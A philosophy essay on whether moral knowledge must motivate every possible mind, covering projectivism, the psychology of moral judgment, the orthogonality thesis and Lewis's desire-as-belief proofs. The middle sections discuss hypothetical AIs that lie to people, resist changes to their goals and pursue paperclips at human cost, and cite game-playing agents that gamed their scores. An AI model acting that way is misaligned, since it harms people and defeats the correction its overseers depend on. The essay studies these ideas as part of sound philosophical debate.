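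A universalist accepts the first of the extra premises, because she thinks moral facts can move every mind, not just people like Jane. The second is still open. A man with a phobia may think the spider in his bath is dangerous because he is afraid of it, but whether he is right depends on its venom. Once he realises that he would have been afraid of any spider, he should stop treating his fear as evidence and find out what species the spider is. Similarly, Nora should not treat the force she feels in her judgment as evidence about Karl. A universalist who relied only on that feeling would have no evidence left, but one with an independent argument would still have that argument.

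### Blackburn and McDowell

Simon Blackburn accepts that we project our attitudes but denies that this is a mistake. In a passage quoted in *Further Problems with Projectivism* (Pölzler 2015), he compares the moral features we ascribe to things with the niceness of an ice cream, which corresponds to the pleasure it gives us. A person can call an ice cream nice without being wrong about its chemistry.

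People make claims about morality that they don't make about ice cream. They say that stealing would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it, and that if stealing is wrong, so is borrowing without permission. Such sentences are hard to make sense of if "Stealing is wrong" merely expresses an attitude, like "Stealing: boo!" In a programme he calls quasi-realism, Blackburn tries to show that people are entitled to talk in these ways even if they are expressing attitudes. He distinguishes two approaches. The fast track is to establish first that moral sentences can be true, from which most of the rest would follow. The slow track is to account for each kind of sentence in turn, and here he has even tried to construct a logic for interjections.

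The usual worry is that if Blackburn's quasi-realism succeeds, he will have no disagreement left with realists. A quasi-realist who says that stealing is wrong, that this is true, and that it would remain true whatever anyone felt sounds exactly like a realist. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell the two views apart, but it gives universalists little help, because Nora can sincerely say that lighting the pile would be wrong even if nobody minded without predicting what Karl would feel.

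In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell agrees with Mackie that ordinary evaluative thought seems to respond to aspects of the world. He defends this appearance in another way, by comparing values to colours. On a view that goes back to John Locke, a tomato's redness is its power to look a certain way to normal human viewers in ordinary light. We can't explain what redness is without mentioning viewers, but the tomato has this power even in a closed fridge, and anyone who calls it green is mistaken. If wrongness is similar, it can depend on human responses in general without depending on what any one person feels.

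Mackie criticised accounts of this kind, and according to Joyce he even doubted that powers or dispositions exist. Hume's position is less clear. He said that sounds and smells "really exist no where", which suggests that he would not have accepted Locke's powers as a way to save the appearances. Yet he defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and *The Nature of Morals Founded on the Human Fabric* notes that he called those who deny the reality of morals disingenuous.

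The comparison with colour also leaves out fault. Many people think that cruelty *deserves* disapproval and that Karl is at fault for not feeling any, but no one thinks a colour-blind man is at fault for not seeing that a tomato is red. If they are right about Karl, a moral realist has to explain why he is at fault, and cruelty's power to arouse feelings in normal humans isn't enough to do that. But she does not have to hold that every mind feels the pull. A tomato is still red when a colour-blind man can't see that it is, and he can learn its colour from other people.

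### Evidence about how people think of morality

Minimal projectivism makes two claims that psychologists can test, one about what moral experience is like and one about what causes it. The first is that people experience morality as objective, which Joyce takes to mean independent of the mental states of the person judging. When he surveyed the research in 2009, he thought that studies by Nichols and Folds-Bennett (2003) and by Goodwin and Darley (2008) came closest to testing this claim. But he objected that they measured people's beliefs about morality rather than their experience of it. People can experience something in a way they know to be wrong, as when a straight stick in water looks bent. He also thought that Goodwin and Darley used a misguided notion of objectivity.

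Pölzler raises a different objection. He argues that several prominent studies confused whether people think moral judgments are attempts to state facts with whether they think there are any such facts. An error theorist, for example, thinks that moral judgments are attempts to state facts but that no such facts exist. On Pölzler's reinterpretation, Goodwin and Darley found that people who treated a moral statement as an attempt to state a fact tended to agree with it more strongly than people who did not. Wright, Grandjean and McWhite (2013) used two questions to find out how people thought of each moral issue and found no such link.

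Even a clear result would have little bearing on universalism. Someone who says that cruelty is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion may never have considered whether this fact would motivate a mind like Karl's, and could consistently say that it would not.

The evidence for the second claim, that emotions cause the experience, is weaker than some projectivists have suggested. Much of it comes from two 2008 studies of disgust by Schnall and colleagues. In the first study, some people rated how wrong various acts were after the experimenters had disgusted them, for instance by using a foul-smelling spray in the room. In one of that study's four experiments, the first, disgust made judgments harsher for only some of the acts, and by an average of about 0.6 on a seven-point scale. In the second study, everyone watched a film clip featuring a dirty toilet. Some then did a task with words such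 as "pure" and "clean", or washed their hands. The table gives average ratings, with higher numbers meaning harsher judgments.

| Experiment in the second study | Scale | With cleansing | Without cleansing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine points | 4.98 | 5.81 |
| Second | Seven points | 4.73 | 5.43 |

These differences are modest, and Pölzler reports that they were significant for only one of six acts in the first experiment and two of six in the second. He also cites a brain-imaging study by Greene and colleagues (2001), in which people thinking about dilemmas that involved harming someone impersonally showed very little activity in areas associated with emotion. If people can reach moral judgments with so little emotion, emotion is probably not the main cause of all moral judgments.

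The disgust studies are weaker evidence against projectivism than they seem, because a bad smell has nothing to do with the acts people were judging. Hume and Mackie thought we project our feelings *about the act*, and these could matter a great deal even if an unrelated feeling matters little. The brain-imaging result is harder to reconcile with projectivism, at least for judgments about impersonal harm.

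Pölzler adds that people's openness to moral views other than their own affects whether they experience morality as objective, and openness is not an emotion. If so, Hume and Mackie were at best partly right about where the experience comes from. But people could still overestimate how widely others share their responses. Someone who has rarely met anyone who disagrees with her about cruelty might assume that any mind would feel as she does, even if no strong emotion leads her to think so.

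## Arguments from the range of possible minds

Anyone who accuses universalists of projection needs an independent reason to think that Karl is possible. Yudkowsky and others have looked for one in the variety of minds that could exist. They offer three arguments with different weaknesses. The first is based on the number of possible minds, the second on a way to build a mind that withholds assent, and the third on a machine that can predict everything people say about right and wrong but acts only to make paperclips.

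### Counting minds

Yudkowsky gave the counting argument in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). He considers only minds whose full specification fits in a trillion bits. There could be around 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. Each one could make the claim "all minds do X" false or the claim "at least one mind does X" true. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he infers that for any argument, however convincing people find it, at least one possible mind will not accept it.

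A large number of possible minds is not enough to show that some of them lack a given property. Suppose there are N possible minds and each has the same small chance ε of lacking the property, independently of the others. The chance that all of them have it is then (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a billion and N is 2 to the power of a trillion, this is practically zero. But if minds have the property by necessity, ε is zero and the chance that they all have it is 1 however many there are, just as every even number is divisible by two even though there are infinitely many of them.

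Universalists think that feeling some pull is a necessary part of knowing certain facts, so they set ε to zero. The counting argument works against them only if we already assume they are wrong. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this, since he claims only that for almost any *logically consistent* property we can imagine, some possible mind has it. Universalists deny that a mind could consistently know that lighting the brush pile is wrong and feel no pull against it.

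The argument works better against a careless inference from humans to all minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but that their brains were nearly identical in design. If everyone Nora has met feels as she does, and she concludes that every mind would, she is generalising from a small cluster of very similar minds.

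### Building a mind that does not assent

Yudkowsky's other argument starts from the fact that every thought takes place in some physical system. If one system responds to an argument in one way, we should be able to specify another that responds differently. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. If we insist that the argument must convince this mind too, we have to suppose that something nobody built into it will reset the transistor.

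Yudkowsky argues that a mind's program is the mind itself, not something that gives the mind instructions. Any part that reviews the rest is also something an engineer had to put there. He is responding to people who imagine that every mind has a reasonable core, which could review the mind's programming and overrule it when it met a good enough argument.

This reasoning is persuasive against anyone who thinks that some argument would convince every physical system. But universalism is about minds that *know* a fact, and a mind whose transistor reads −3 volts has not accepted the fact. Suppose an engineer copies Nora and gives the copy a grey man who steps in just before she would conclude that lighting the pile is wrong. The copy never believes that lighting it is wrong, so she doesn't know that it is, and a universalist can admit that she feels nothing.

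To build Karl, the engineer would have to block the motivation that follows the conclusion without changing the conclusion itself. This is possible if the two are separate states. But a universalist can say that they are a single state, so removing the motivation also removes the knowledge. The transistor story doesn't show which view is right.

### The paperclip maximiser

A machine that wanted something else from the start would be a better candidate for a mind that knows the fact but isn't motivated by it. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, even a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent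 for long.

Arbital supports the orthogonality thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty earning the money. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for one that produced a lot, and we would still remember to eat. A machine that simply wanted paperclips could answer the same factual questions just as well without being paid. The weak form of the thesis implies only that some such machine is possible. The strong form adds that the machine need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at thinking about itself.

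The machine would also have to study people, since they could help or hinder it. It could predict Nora's refusal to light the brush pile, the reasons she will give, and the lie that would change her mind. If lighting the pile led to one more paperclip, the machine would light it. It would not be disagreeing with Nora about whether hedgehogs matter, because it ranks plans by how many paperclips they lead to and makes no judgment about which outcome is better.

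The machine would not change its goals on reflection either. Arbital compares it to Gandhi, who does not want people killed and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. The machine would likewise refuse to become kind, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

Nobody has built a machine like this. Arbital relies partly on mathematical descriptions of agents that could pursue any goal but would need far more computing power than is practical. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* makes a stronger claim about real machines: if humans can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals.

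In the comments on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects that 99 per cent confidence is much too high if the thesis means that machines could pursue every goal with the greatest possible efficiency. His doubts don't help universalists, because he thinks that if powerful machines can't pursue some goals, human values are much more likely than paperclips to be among them.

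### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

The arguments from counting and construction apply equally to arithmetic. There are just as many chances that some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5, and an engineer could put a grey man under the transistor that registers the answer 4.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) extends the point to logic and science. Some possible minds accept "A" and "if A then B" but will not infer "B". Others expect that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Suppose two minds have each drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. The first uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of red balls and two to the number of draws. It puts the probability that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Yudkowsky notes that the other mind can follow the laws of probability just as strictly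 from different starting assumptions and arrive at 2/7.

The two arguments show at most that there is no truth every possible mind would accept, not that there are no truths in arithmetic or morality. There is still a fact about which balls are in the barrel, and 2 + 2 is still 4. A mind that no argument could persuade is no more reason to doubt moral realism than a creationist whom no evidence could persuade is to doubt the age of the Earth.

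Many people will still feel that paperclips are different. In the discussion below the 2013 post, one reader distinguishes arguments that would convince any mind at all from arguments that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The reader thinks all sane minds would eventually accept something close to relativity, but that a sane paperclip maximiser would never come to value life.

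Arbital explains the difference by how each oddity affects planning. An agent that gets its sums wrong plans badly. For example, if it needs wire for two boxes of paperclips and then two more, it will buy enough for five. An agent that wants paperclips instead of happiness can plan as well as anyone.

The two agents also differ in how they correct themselves. An agent that believes the sky is green has a reason, by its own standards, to check a sensor and perhaps change its mind, because it knows that the reading depends on the sky's colour. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to let a sensor reading change what it wants, because it would not expect that change to lead to more paperclips.

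The contrast is not perfectly sharp, because some false beliefs never affect a person's plans. A creationist can be an excellent bridge engineer. A moral realist might say that the paperclip machine is like this engineer, and plans well without knowing a moral truth because its plans don't depend on it. Arbital's contrast supports the claim that a good planner need not *care* what is right, but it doesn't show whether the machine *knows* what is right, and a universalist will dispute that it does.

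### Whether the machine understands rightness

A universalist can accept that the machine is possible but deny that it truly understands rightness. Arbital lists this reply and compares it to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a generalisation about Scotsmen by refusing to count any exception as a true Scotsman. The machine can predict what people will say and think about rightness with extreme accuracy, and its supposed lack of understanding causes no errors in its other predictions, so it is hard to see what it fails to understand.

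The reply has more substance than the comparison suggests. Someone could predict everything people say about a thing without understanding it, as in Hume's example of the taste of pineapple. But we can find out whether someone has tasted a pineapple without asking what she wants. A universalist needs a similar test of the machine's understanding, one that doesn't depend on its motivation, and must then show that no mind could pass it and stay unmoved.

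Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that the reply wouldn't reassure anyone worried about such machines. He grants unrestricted judgment internalism, but points out that a machine could still call killing wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the machine didn't make a genuine moral judgment, perhaps because it used "wrong" without meaning it. So a universalist can save her thesis this way, but she can't then use it to predict that an intelligent machine will behave well.

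### Truths that would rule out some goals

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) sets out an objection to the orthogonality thesis. Suppose that certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever has them, and that more intelligent minds have more true beliefs. Then a superintelligent mind, one far more intelligent than any human, would need to have certain goals and could not have others. Some of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom describes would therefore be impossible.

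Bostrom had already answered much of this in 2012. If Hume is right that beliefs never motivate without a desire, the objection fails. If Hume is wrong, a very intelligent mind might still never acquire the beliefs that motivate on their own, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent could also plan very well but lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. Bostrom makes a similar point with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

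Two of these answers are compatible with universalism. If stronger desires override the motivation a moral fact provides, the machine still has that motivation, which is all universalists need to claim. If the machine lacks a faculty for understanding moral facts, it doesn't know them and is not a counterexample. So although Arbital presents orthogonality and universalism as contradictory, Bostrom can defend orthogonality without refuting universalism. The two views conflict over a machine that fully understands the moral facts and has no goal except making paperclips.

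*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that Bostrom's point about the missing faculty restricts his thesis more than he suggests. A machine whose plans affect people has to predict what they will do. If people act partly on moral truths, the machine will have to learn those truths, and if they are self-motivating, learning them will motivate it. A machine could then pursue a harmful goal only if its plans were too small or too remote for people to notice, or if it were so powerful that their resistance made no difference.

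The weak step is the one about learning. A historian explaining how a seventeenth-century village treated an old woman needs to know that the villagers believed in witches, not whether witches existed. Similarly, a machine could predict Nora's behaviour from what she *believes* to be wrong without forming a view about what is wrong. *The Domain of Orthogonality* itself allows that merely implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate.

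*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes a bolder argument. It argues that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which are not facts about the physical world, it should be able to discover moral truths too. The machine would then see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The author puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50 per cent.

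The same author warns that picturing a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can picture a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, yet we would expect a superintelligent machine to accept evolution. This is a good reason to distrust imagination here. But the argument still needs to show that an agent who sees that something is worth pursuing will pursue it. The author defends this step by saying what a fully rational agent would do, whereas Bostrom claims only that the machine would be good at planning.

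### Häggström's three conditions

The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that a machine more intelligent than humans in every domain would also be better at ethics, so it would realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips and would change its goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine needs some standard for comparing goals. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will judge a switch to, say, protecting ecosystems by whether that would lead to more paperclips, and usually it would not.

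He describes one exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees to change its goal, but only because the change will result in more paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine could have a stable goal of this kind. That assumption would be false if three things were all true:

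1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If there is no objective morality, the machine has none to discover. If there is one but intelligence is not enough to find it, the machine may never learn it. And if knowing it does not compel action, the machine may learn it and go on making paperclips. People might still build a machine with good goals, but they could not count on it to acquire those goals by learning.

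The third condition is stronger than universalism, which requires only some motivation. Even if all three conditions held, the result might not be good for us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that if the true morality requires maximizing pleasure, a superintelligent machine would have strong reason to replace human beings with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65.35 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7 and 41 per cent of them favour both views. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests that the true figure is well below the maximum. These figures also include supporters of every kind of internalism, not just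 the universalist version. Arbital reports no known defenders of the universalist version among people familiar with the more advanced arguments for orthogonality.

### Which minds are likely

Several recent critics focus more on which minds are likely to exist than on which are possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. It objects that classical decision theory assumes that knowledge and values are independent by giving them separate variables. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the mathematics as evidence, because we can write down separate variables whether or not knowledge and values are independent in real minds.

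Dung cites as evidence that engineers can train an AI system to maximise almost any score they choose, and that the system may become very good at it even when the score is silly. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether engineers could choose the score so freely for a system that could solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

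*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that any agent with a goal has to rank the steps towards it as better or worse, and that a kind of value system emerges from this ranking. That may be so, but a machine that ranks steel wire above string has not made a moral judgment, and its final goal could stay the same even if the argument is right. Readers were discussing *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* in September 2025, and one reply was that a superintelligent machine might well be more likely to discover moral facts but would not be certain to.

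Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks AI systems might come to share our values by discovering the same moral truths, but not if people try to control them by force. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026), by contrast, treats the idea that a more intelligent machine will be more moral as an apparent misconception, and investigates whether people hold it.

If the critics of orthogonality are right about which minds are likely to be built, people who worry about AI have some reason to worry less. A universalist needs a stronger result, because a single possible mind that knew the fact and was not moved by it would refute her, even if no one was likely to build it.

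Current language models can discuss ethics fluently, but their behavior does not settle whether moral knowledge would motivate every possible mind. Developers train them on a great deal of human writing and also train them to behave well, so training alone may explain a model's good behavior. If a model behaves badly, a universalist can reply that it lacked moral knowledge.

There is also no agreement about whether these models understand what they write. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that they cannot reason morally, because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next piece of text and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. Lu adds that their refusal of harmful requests does not show that they intend to do what is right, since the constraints come from outside. Sekatskaya thinks that people who argue from text prediction confuse what a model is trained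 to do with how it does it. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, a system that does so may count as thinking. Until we have a way to tell whether a system knows that an act is wrong, other than by checking whether it refrains, we cannot use its behaviour to test whether such knowledge has to motivate.

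## Whether a belief can motivate without a separate desire

If Karl could know everything Nora knows about the brush pile and still not care, then something besides her knowledge must be moving Nora. Humeans say it is a desire. Anti-Humeans think some beliefs, perhaps including moral ones, can move people by themselves. Universalists need the anti-Humeans to be right unless every possible mind already has the relevant desire.

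### Direction of fit

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man filling his basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list because it has to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because someone who has one tries to make the world match it.

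Michael Smith describes the difference in terms of what each state tends to do. Suppose Nora sees a hedgehog in the pile. If she believed there were none, she will tend to lose the belief. If she wanted there to be none, she will tend to go on wanting that and to do something about it. Humeans can then argue:

1. Anyone who is motivated to do something has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that tends to make one change the world to match it, and any such state is a desire.
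3. A belief tends to change until it matches the world.
4. One state cannot do both of these things about the same content.
5. So a belief never motivates anyone without a separate desire.

The fourth step is hard to deny, because no state could both vanish and persist when Nora sees the hedgehog. But it excludes only a state that is both the belief that the pile is empty and the desire that it be empty. Anti-Humeans have in mind a state whose contents differ, since it is both the belief that moving the pile is *right* and the desire *to move it*. Seeing the unmoved pile gives Nora no evidence that moving it would be wrong, so this state could persist and prompt her to act. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires".

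Smith replies that a person can have the belief without the desire. A severely depressed woman may still believe that she ought to visit her mother but lose all desire to go, which suggests that the belief and the desire were separate states all along. The reply draws on a principle of Hume's. He rejected necessary connections between distinct things, both in the mind and outside it, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*.

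An anti-Humean could say that the woman had a besire when she was well and now has only an ordinary belief. That may be true, but it doesn't help universalists. If someone can hold the same moral claim as an ordinary belief, Karl may hold it that way too.

Smith's account of the two tendencies also has exceptions. Some people keep a belief despite evidence against it, and some stop wanting a job once they hear they won't get it. Humeans could say instead that beliefs *ought* to change when the evidence goes against them, but a moral belief could meet that standard and still motivate someone.

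### Nagel on prudence

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that whenever people act intentionally, we can say that they wanted to do what they did, but he denied that the desire always helps to explain the action. Hunger comes over us, but we arrive at many other desires by thinking, and Nagel called these motivated desires.

Suppose Karl learns in July that his heating will fail in January, and buys firewood although he isn't cold. On Nagel's view, Karl's belief about January can be enough to move him, and we attribute to him a desire to be warm in January because the belief has moved him. Nagel thought this kind of prudence depends on seeing oneself as equally real at every stage of one's life, and that altruism similarly depends on seeing oneself as one person among others who are equally real.

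A Humean will say that Karl already wanted his future to go well. Karl's behaviour fits both explanations, so Nagel offers another argument, an analogy with logic. Someone who accepts "A" and "if A then B" doesn't need a further premise to infer "B". If she did, she would need another premise to apply that one, and so on. At some point she must draw the conclusion without one. Perhaps people can also pass from a belief to a motive without a further desire.

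This makes it plausible that a belief could produce a desire on its own. But some possible minds accept both premises and never infer "B". If the step from belief to motive depends on how a mind works, Karl may take that step when the belief is about his own future but not when it is about hedgehogs.

### McDowell on how a kind person sees things

In papers from the late 1970s, John McDowell argued that a kind person's way of seeing a situation can fully explain what she does. He denied that she first takes in neutral facts and then adds a desire. Suppose it is getting dark and Nora would like to go indoors. If she sees the situation as a fully kind person would, the dark gives her no reason at all to light the pile at once. In McDowell's term, that consideration is "silenced" rather than outweighed by the hedgehogs' pain.

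Karl may agree with every sentence Nora says about the pile, but McDowell would say that Karl still doesn't see it as she does. Critics want a description of what Karl is missing that doesn't mention motivation. McDowell doubts that anyone can give one. He argued that someone who made no attempt to understand a moral community's concerns could not work out how its members would apply their moral words to new cases.

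A paperclip maximiser that could predict how Nora would use "kind" and "cruel" in unfamiliar cases would seem to be a counterexample to McDowell's view. He could answer that understanding her concerns is different from sharing them, but then a mind might understand them and remain unmoved.

McDowell also thinks people acquire this way of seeing through upbringing. Many possible minds may never acquire it, and universalism would imply little about them.

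### Lewis's proof

In *Desire as belief* (1999), a reprint of a 1988 paper, the American philosopher David Lewis describes a department that has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. This looks like a belief overcoming a desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your wish to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like your wish to hire the best candidate, but that cold desires can move people too.

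Nagel could accept that you have the cold desire and say that your belief produced it. To make progress, Lewis turned to decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational belief and choice. It represents how strongly a person believes a proposition A by a number between 0 and 1, her credence C(A). It represents how much she wants A to be true by another number, V(A). C(G | A) is her credence in G on the supposition that A is true. The value of A is an average over the ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true:

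V(A) = Σ V(A and Sᵢ) × C(Sᵢ | A)

Here the Sᵢ are possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Lewis considered an anti-Humean who holds that rational people want things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. On this view, called the desire-as-belief thesis, for each A there is a proposition G, "A would be good", such that V(A) = C(G) for every rational person, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

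Let A be "Somebody moves the pile" and G be "It would be good if somebody moved the pile". A simplified version of the proof that Lewis gave in a 1996 sequel goes like this:

1. Suppose that V(A) = C(G), and that this stays true when Nora learns something.
2. Learning A doesn't change V(A). The weights in the average are already credences given A, and Lewis assumes that the values of fully specified possibilities stay fixed.
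3. After she learns A, her credence in G is C(G | A), so V(A) must now equal C(G | A).
4. So C(G | A) = C(G), whatever Nora's credences were at the start.

Credences that violate the last equation are easy to find. Suppose Nora thinks A and G are independent and gives each a credence of 1/2. She then learns only that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
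|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A but not G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| G but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

C(G) rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But A is true in two of the remaining possibilities and G is true in one of those two, so C(G | A) is still 1/2. V(A) would have to equal both 2/3 and 1/2. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) instead use the information that A and G are not both true. With Nora's numbers, C(G) would then be 1/3 and C(G | A) would be 0.

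Requiring only that value and credence be nearly equal, or proportional, doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit point out that value can be far higher or far lower than credence. Graham Oddie thought that the result, if sound, would come about as close as an argument could to refuting realism about value, but he argued that it was not sound. Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but think that realists can accept it too.

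### Conditional belief and desire by necessity

In 1989 Huw Price suggested that V(A) should equal C(G | A) instead of C(G). We would then want A as much as we believe it would be good *if it were true*. In the example, V(A) and C(G | A) both stay at 1/2 when Nora learns "A or G", and the contradiction disappears.

Lewis's reply is easiest to follow if we apply Price's equation to a possibility W that settles everything, including what is good. The credence that W is good, given that W is true, is then 1 or 0 whatever anyone believes. Every rational person must therefore give W the same value. If we collect all the possibilities with value 1 into a single proposition, H, then V(A) = C(H | A) for everyone. All rational people want H to be true, and want other things to the degree that they make H likely.

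Lewis called this "desire by necessity". He agreed that it was a form of anti-Humeanism, but thought it was the wrong one. On this view, beliefs only help people work out how to satisfy the basic desire, as Hume held, and do not produce the desire itself.

Lewis derived this result from Price's equation but did not argue that the equation is true of every mind. A paperclip maximiser could have perfectly consistent credences and values and not want H at all. So the result does not establish the conclusion universalists might welcome, that Karl wants H too if he is rational.

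Like the original thesis, Price's equation is flawed because it treats things as either good or not good, with no degrees of goodness. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) imagine two friends, Ann and Bob, falling overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so on the original thesis the value of saving her is close to 1. Saving both should be worth about twice as much, but a credence can't exceed 1. If your credence were 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be, the thesis would imply that you want to save both only about 5 per cent more than you want to save Ann alone.

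Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that we want things according to how much good we expect from them:

V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ | A)

Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Suppose the world is good to degree 10 if only one of two friends, Ann and Bob, survives and to degree 20 if both do. Suppose also that Bob has a one in ten chance of surviving if Ann is saved. The value of saving Ann is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and the value of saving both is 20.

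Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept this formula, though they will disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) treats Broome's proposal and desire by necessity as the same thesis and argues that, except in trivial cases, it conflicts with three other reasonable conditions.

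### Causal decision theory

Lewis's proof uses evidential decision theory, which evaluates A by how welcome the news of A would be, whereas causal decision theory evaluates A by what it would bring about. The two theories can rank acts differently, as in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she predicted you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. The news that you will take both is bad, because the closed box is then probably empty. But taking both will leave you a thousand dollars richer than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains.

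On the causal measure, learning that you will take both boxes can greatly reduce the value of taking them, because you now expect to find only a thousand dollars. Learning A can therefore change the value of A, so Lewis's second step fails. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest this as one reply for anti-Humeans. They also suggest replying that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents, or that decision theory cannot express what anti-Humeans believe.

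Lewis himself favoured causal decision theory for what to *choose*, but thought the evidential measure was right for what we *want*. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, finds both sides appealing. It seems odd to want something all things considered, be able to bring it about, and yet be rational in doing the opposite. But if you woke up the next day having forgotten your choice, you would probably hope that you had taken one box.

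Williams also shows that the problem can return for people who know the objective chances and match their credences to them. For these people, the causal version of the desire-as-belief thesis requires A and G to be independent according to those chances, and the "A or G" example breaks that independence too. One formulation of causal decision theory avoids his proof, but he thinks there are other reasons to reject that formulation. According to Stefánsson and Bradley, the case of Ann and Bob refutes the simple causal thesis anyway.

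### Goodness that depends on the judge

Lewis's proof assumes that G is the same proposition before and after Nora learns something. Hájek and Pettit suggest that G might change, much as the content of "I am hungry" changes with the speaker. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", for example, then a change in Nora's attitudes also changes what would make the sentence true. Her desire could then always match her credence in whatever "A is good" currently means for her.

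Lewis anticipated this and thought it was too easy. If we can choose a new proposition each time, we can almost always find one whose credence happens to equal V(A), but nothing makes that proposition the claim that A is objectively good.

The earlier problem about disagreement returns here, because Nora and Karl could say opposite things about the pile and both be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people usually assume they have similar minds, so a difference in attitudes suggests that at least one of them has made a mistake. That may be reasonable between two ordinary people, but it isn't between Nora and Karl if Karl's mind is unlike any human one.

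Hájek and Pettit's proposal about "right" is more attractive to realists. On many consequentialist views, the right act for Nora is the one that produces the most good by her own estimate of the probabilities. What is good can then stay fixed while only the probabilities depend on her. This blocks Lewis's objection to a link between judging an act right and wanting to do it, but it doesn't establish the link. Hájek and Pettit also concede that their proposal may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view, since they think he was separating desires from beliefs about a world independent of those desires. Universalists need such beliefs to be able to motivate.

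### Whether learning A leaves its value unchanged

Bradley and List divide each possible world into the facts about what happens and the facts about what is good. If Nora treats the two as independent, learning only about what happens will never change her credence in G, and she can satisfy the desire-as-belief thesis for propositions about what happens. "A or G" causes trouble because it combines a claim about what happens with a claim about what is good.

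However, people often treat facts as evidence about value. If a wise neighbour moves the pile, Nora may take this as a sign that moving it is good. Bradley and List reply that it would then be unsurprising if learning A changed how much she values it, so Lewis's second step is no longer plausible. They conclude that whenever his argument is valid, at least one of its premises is false.

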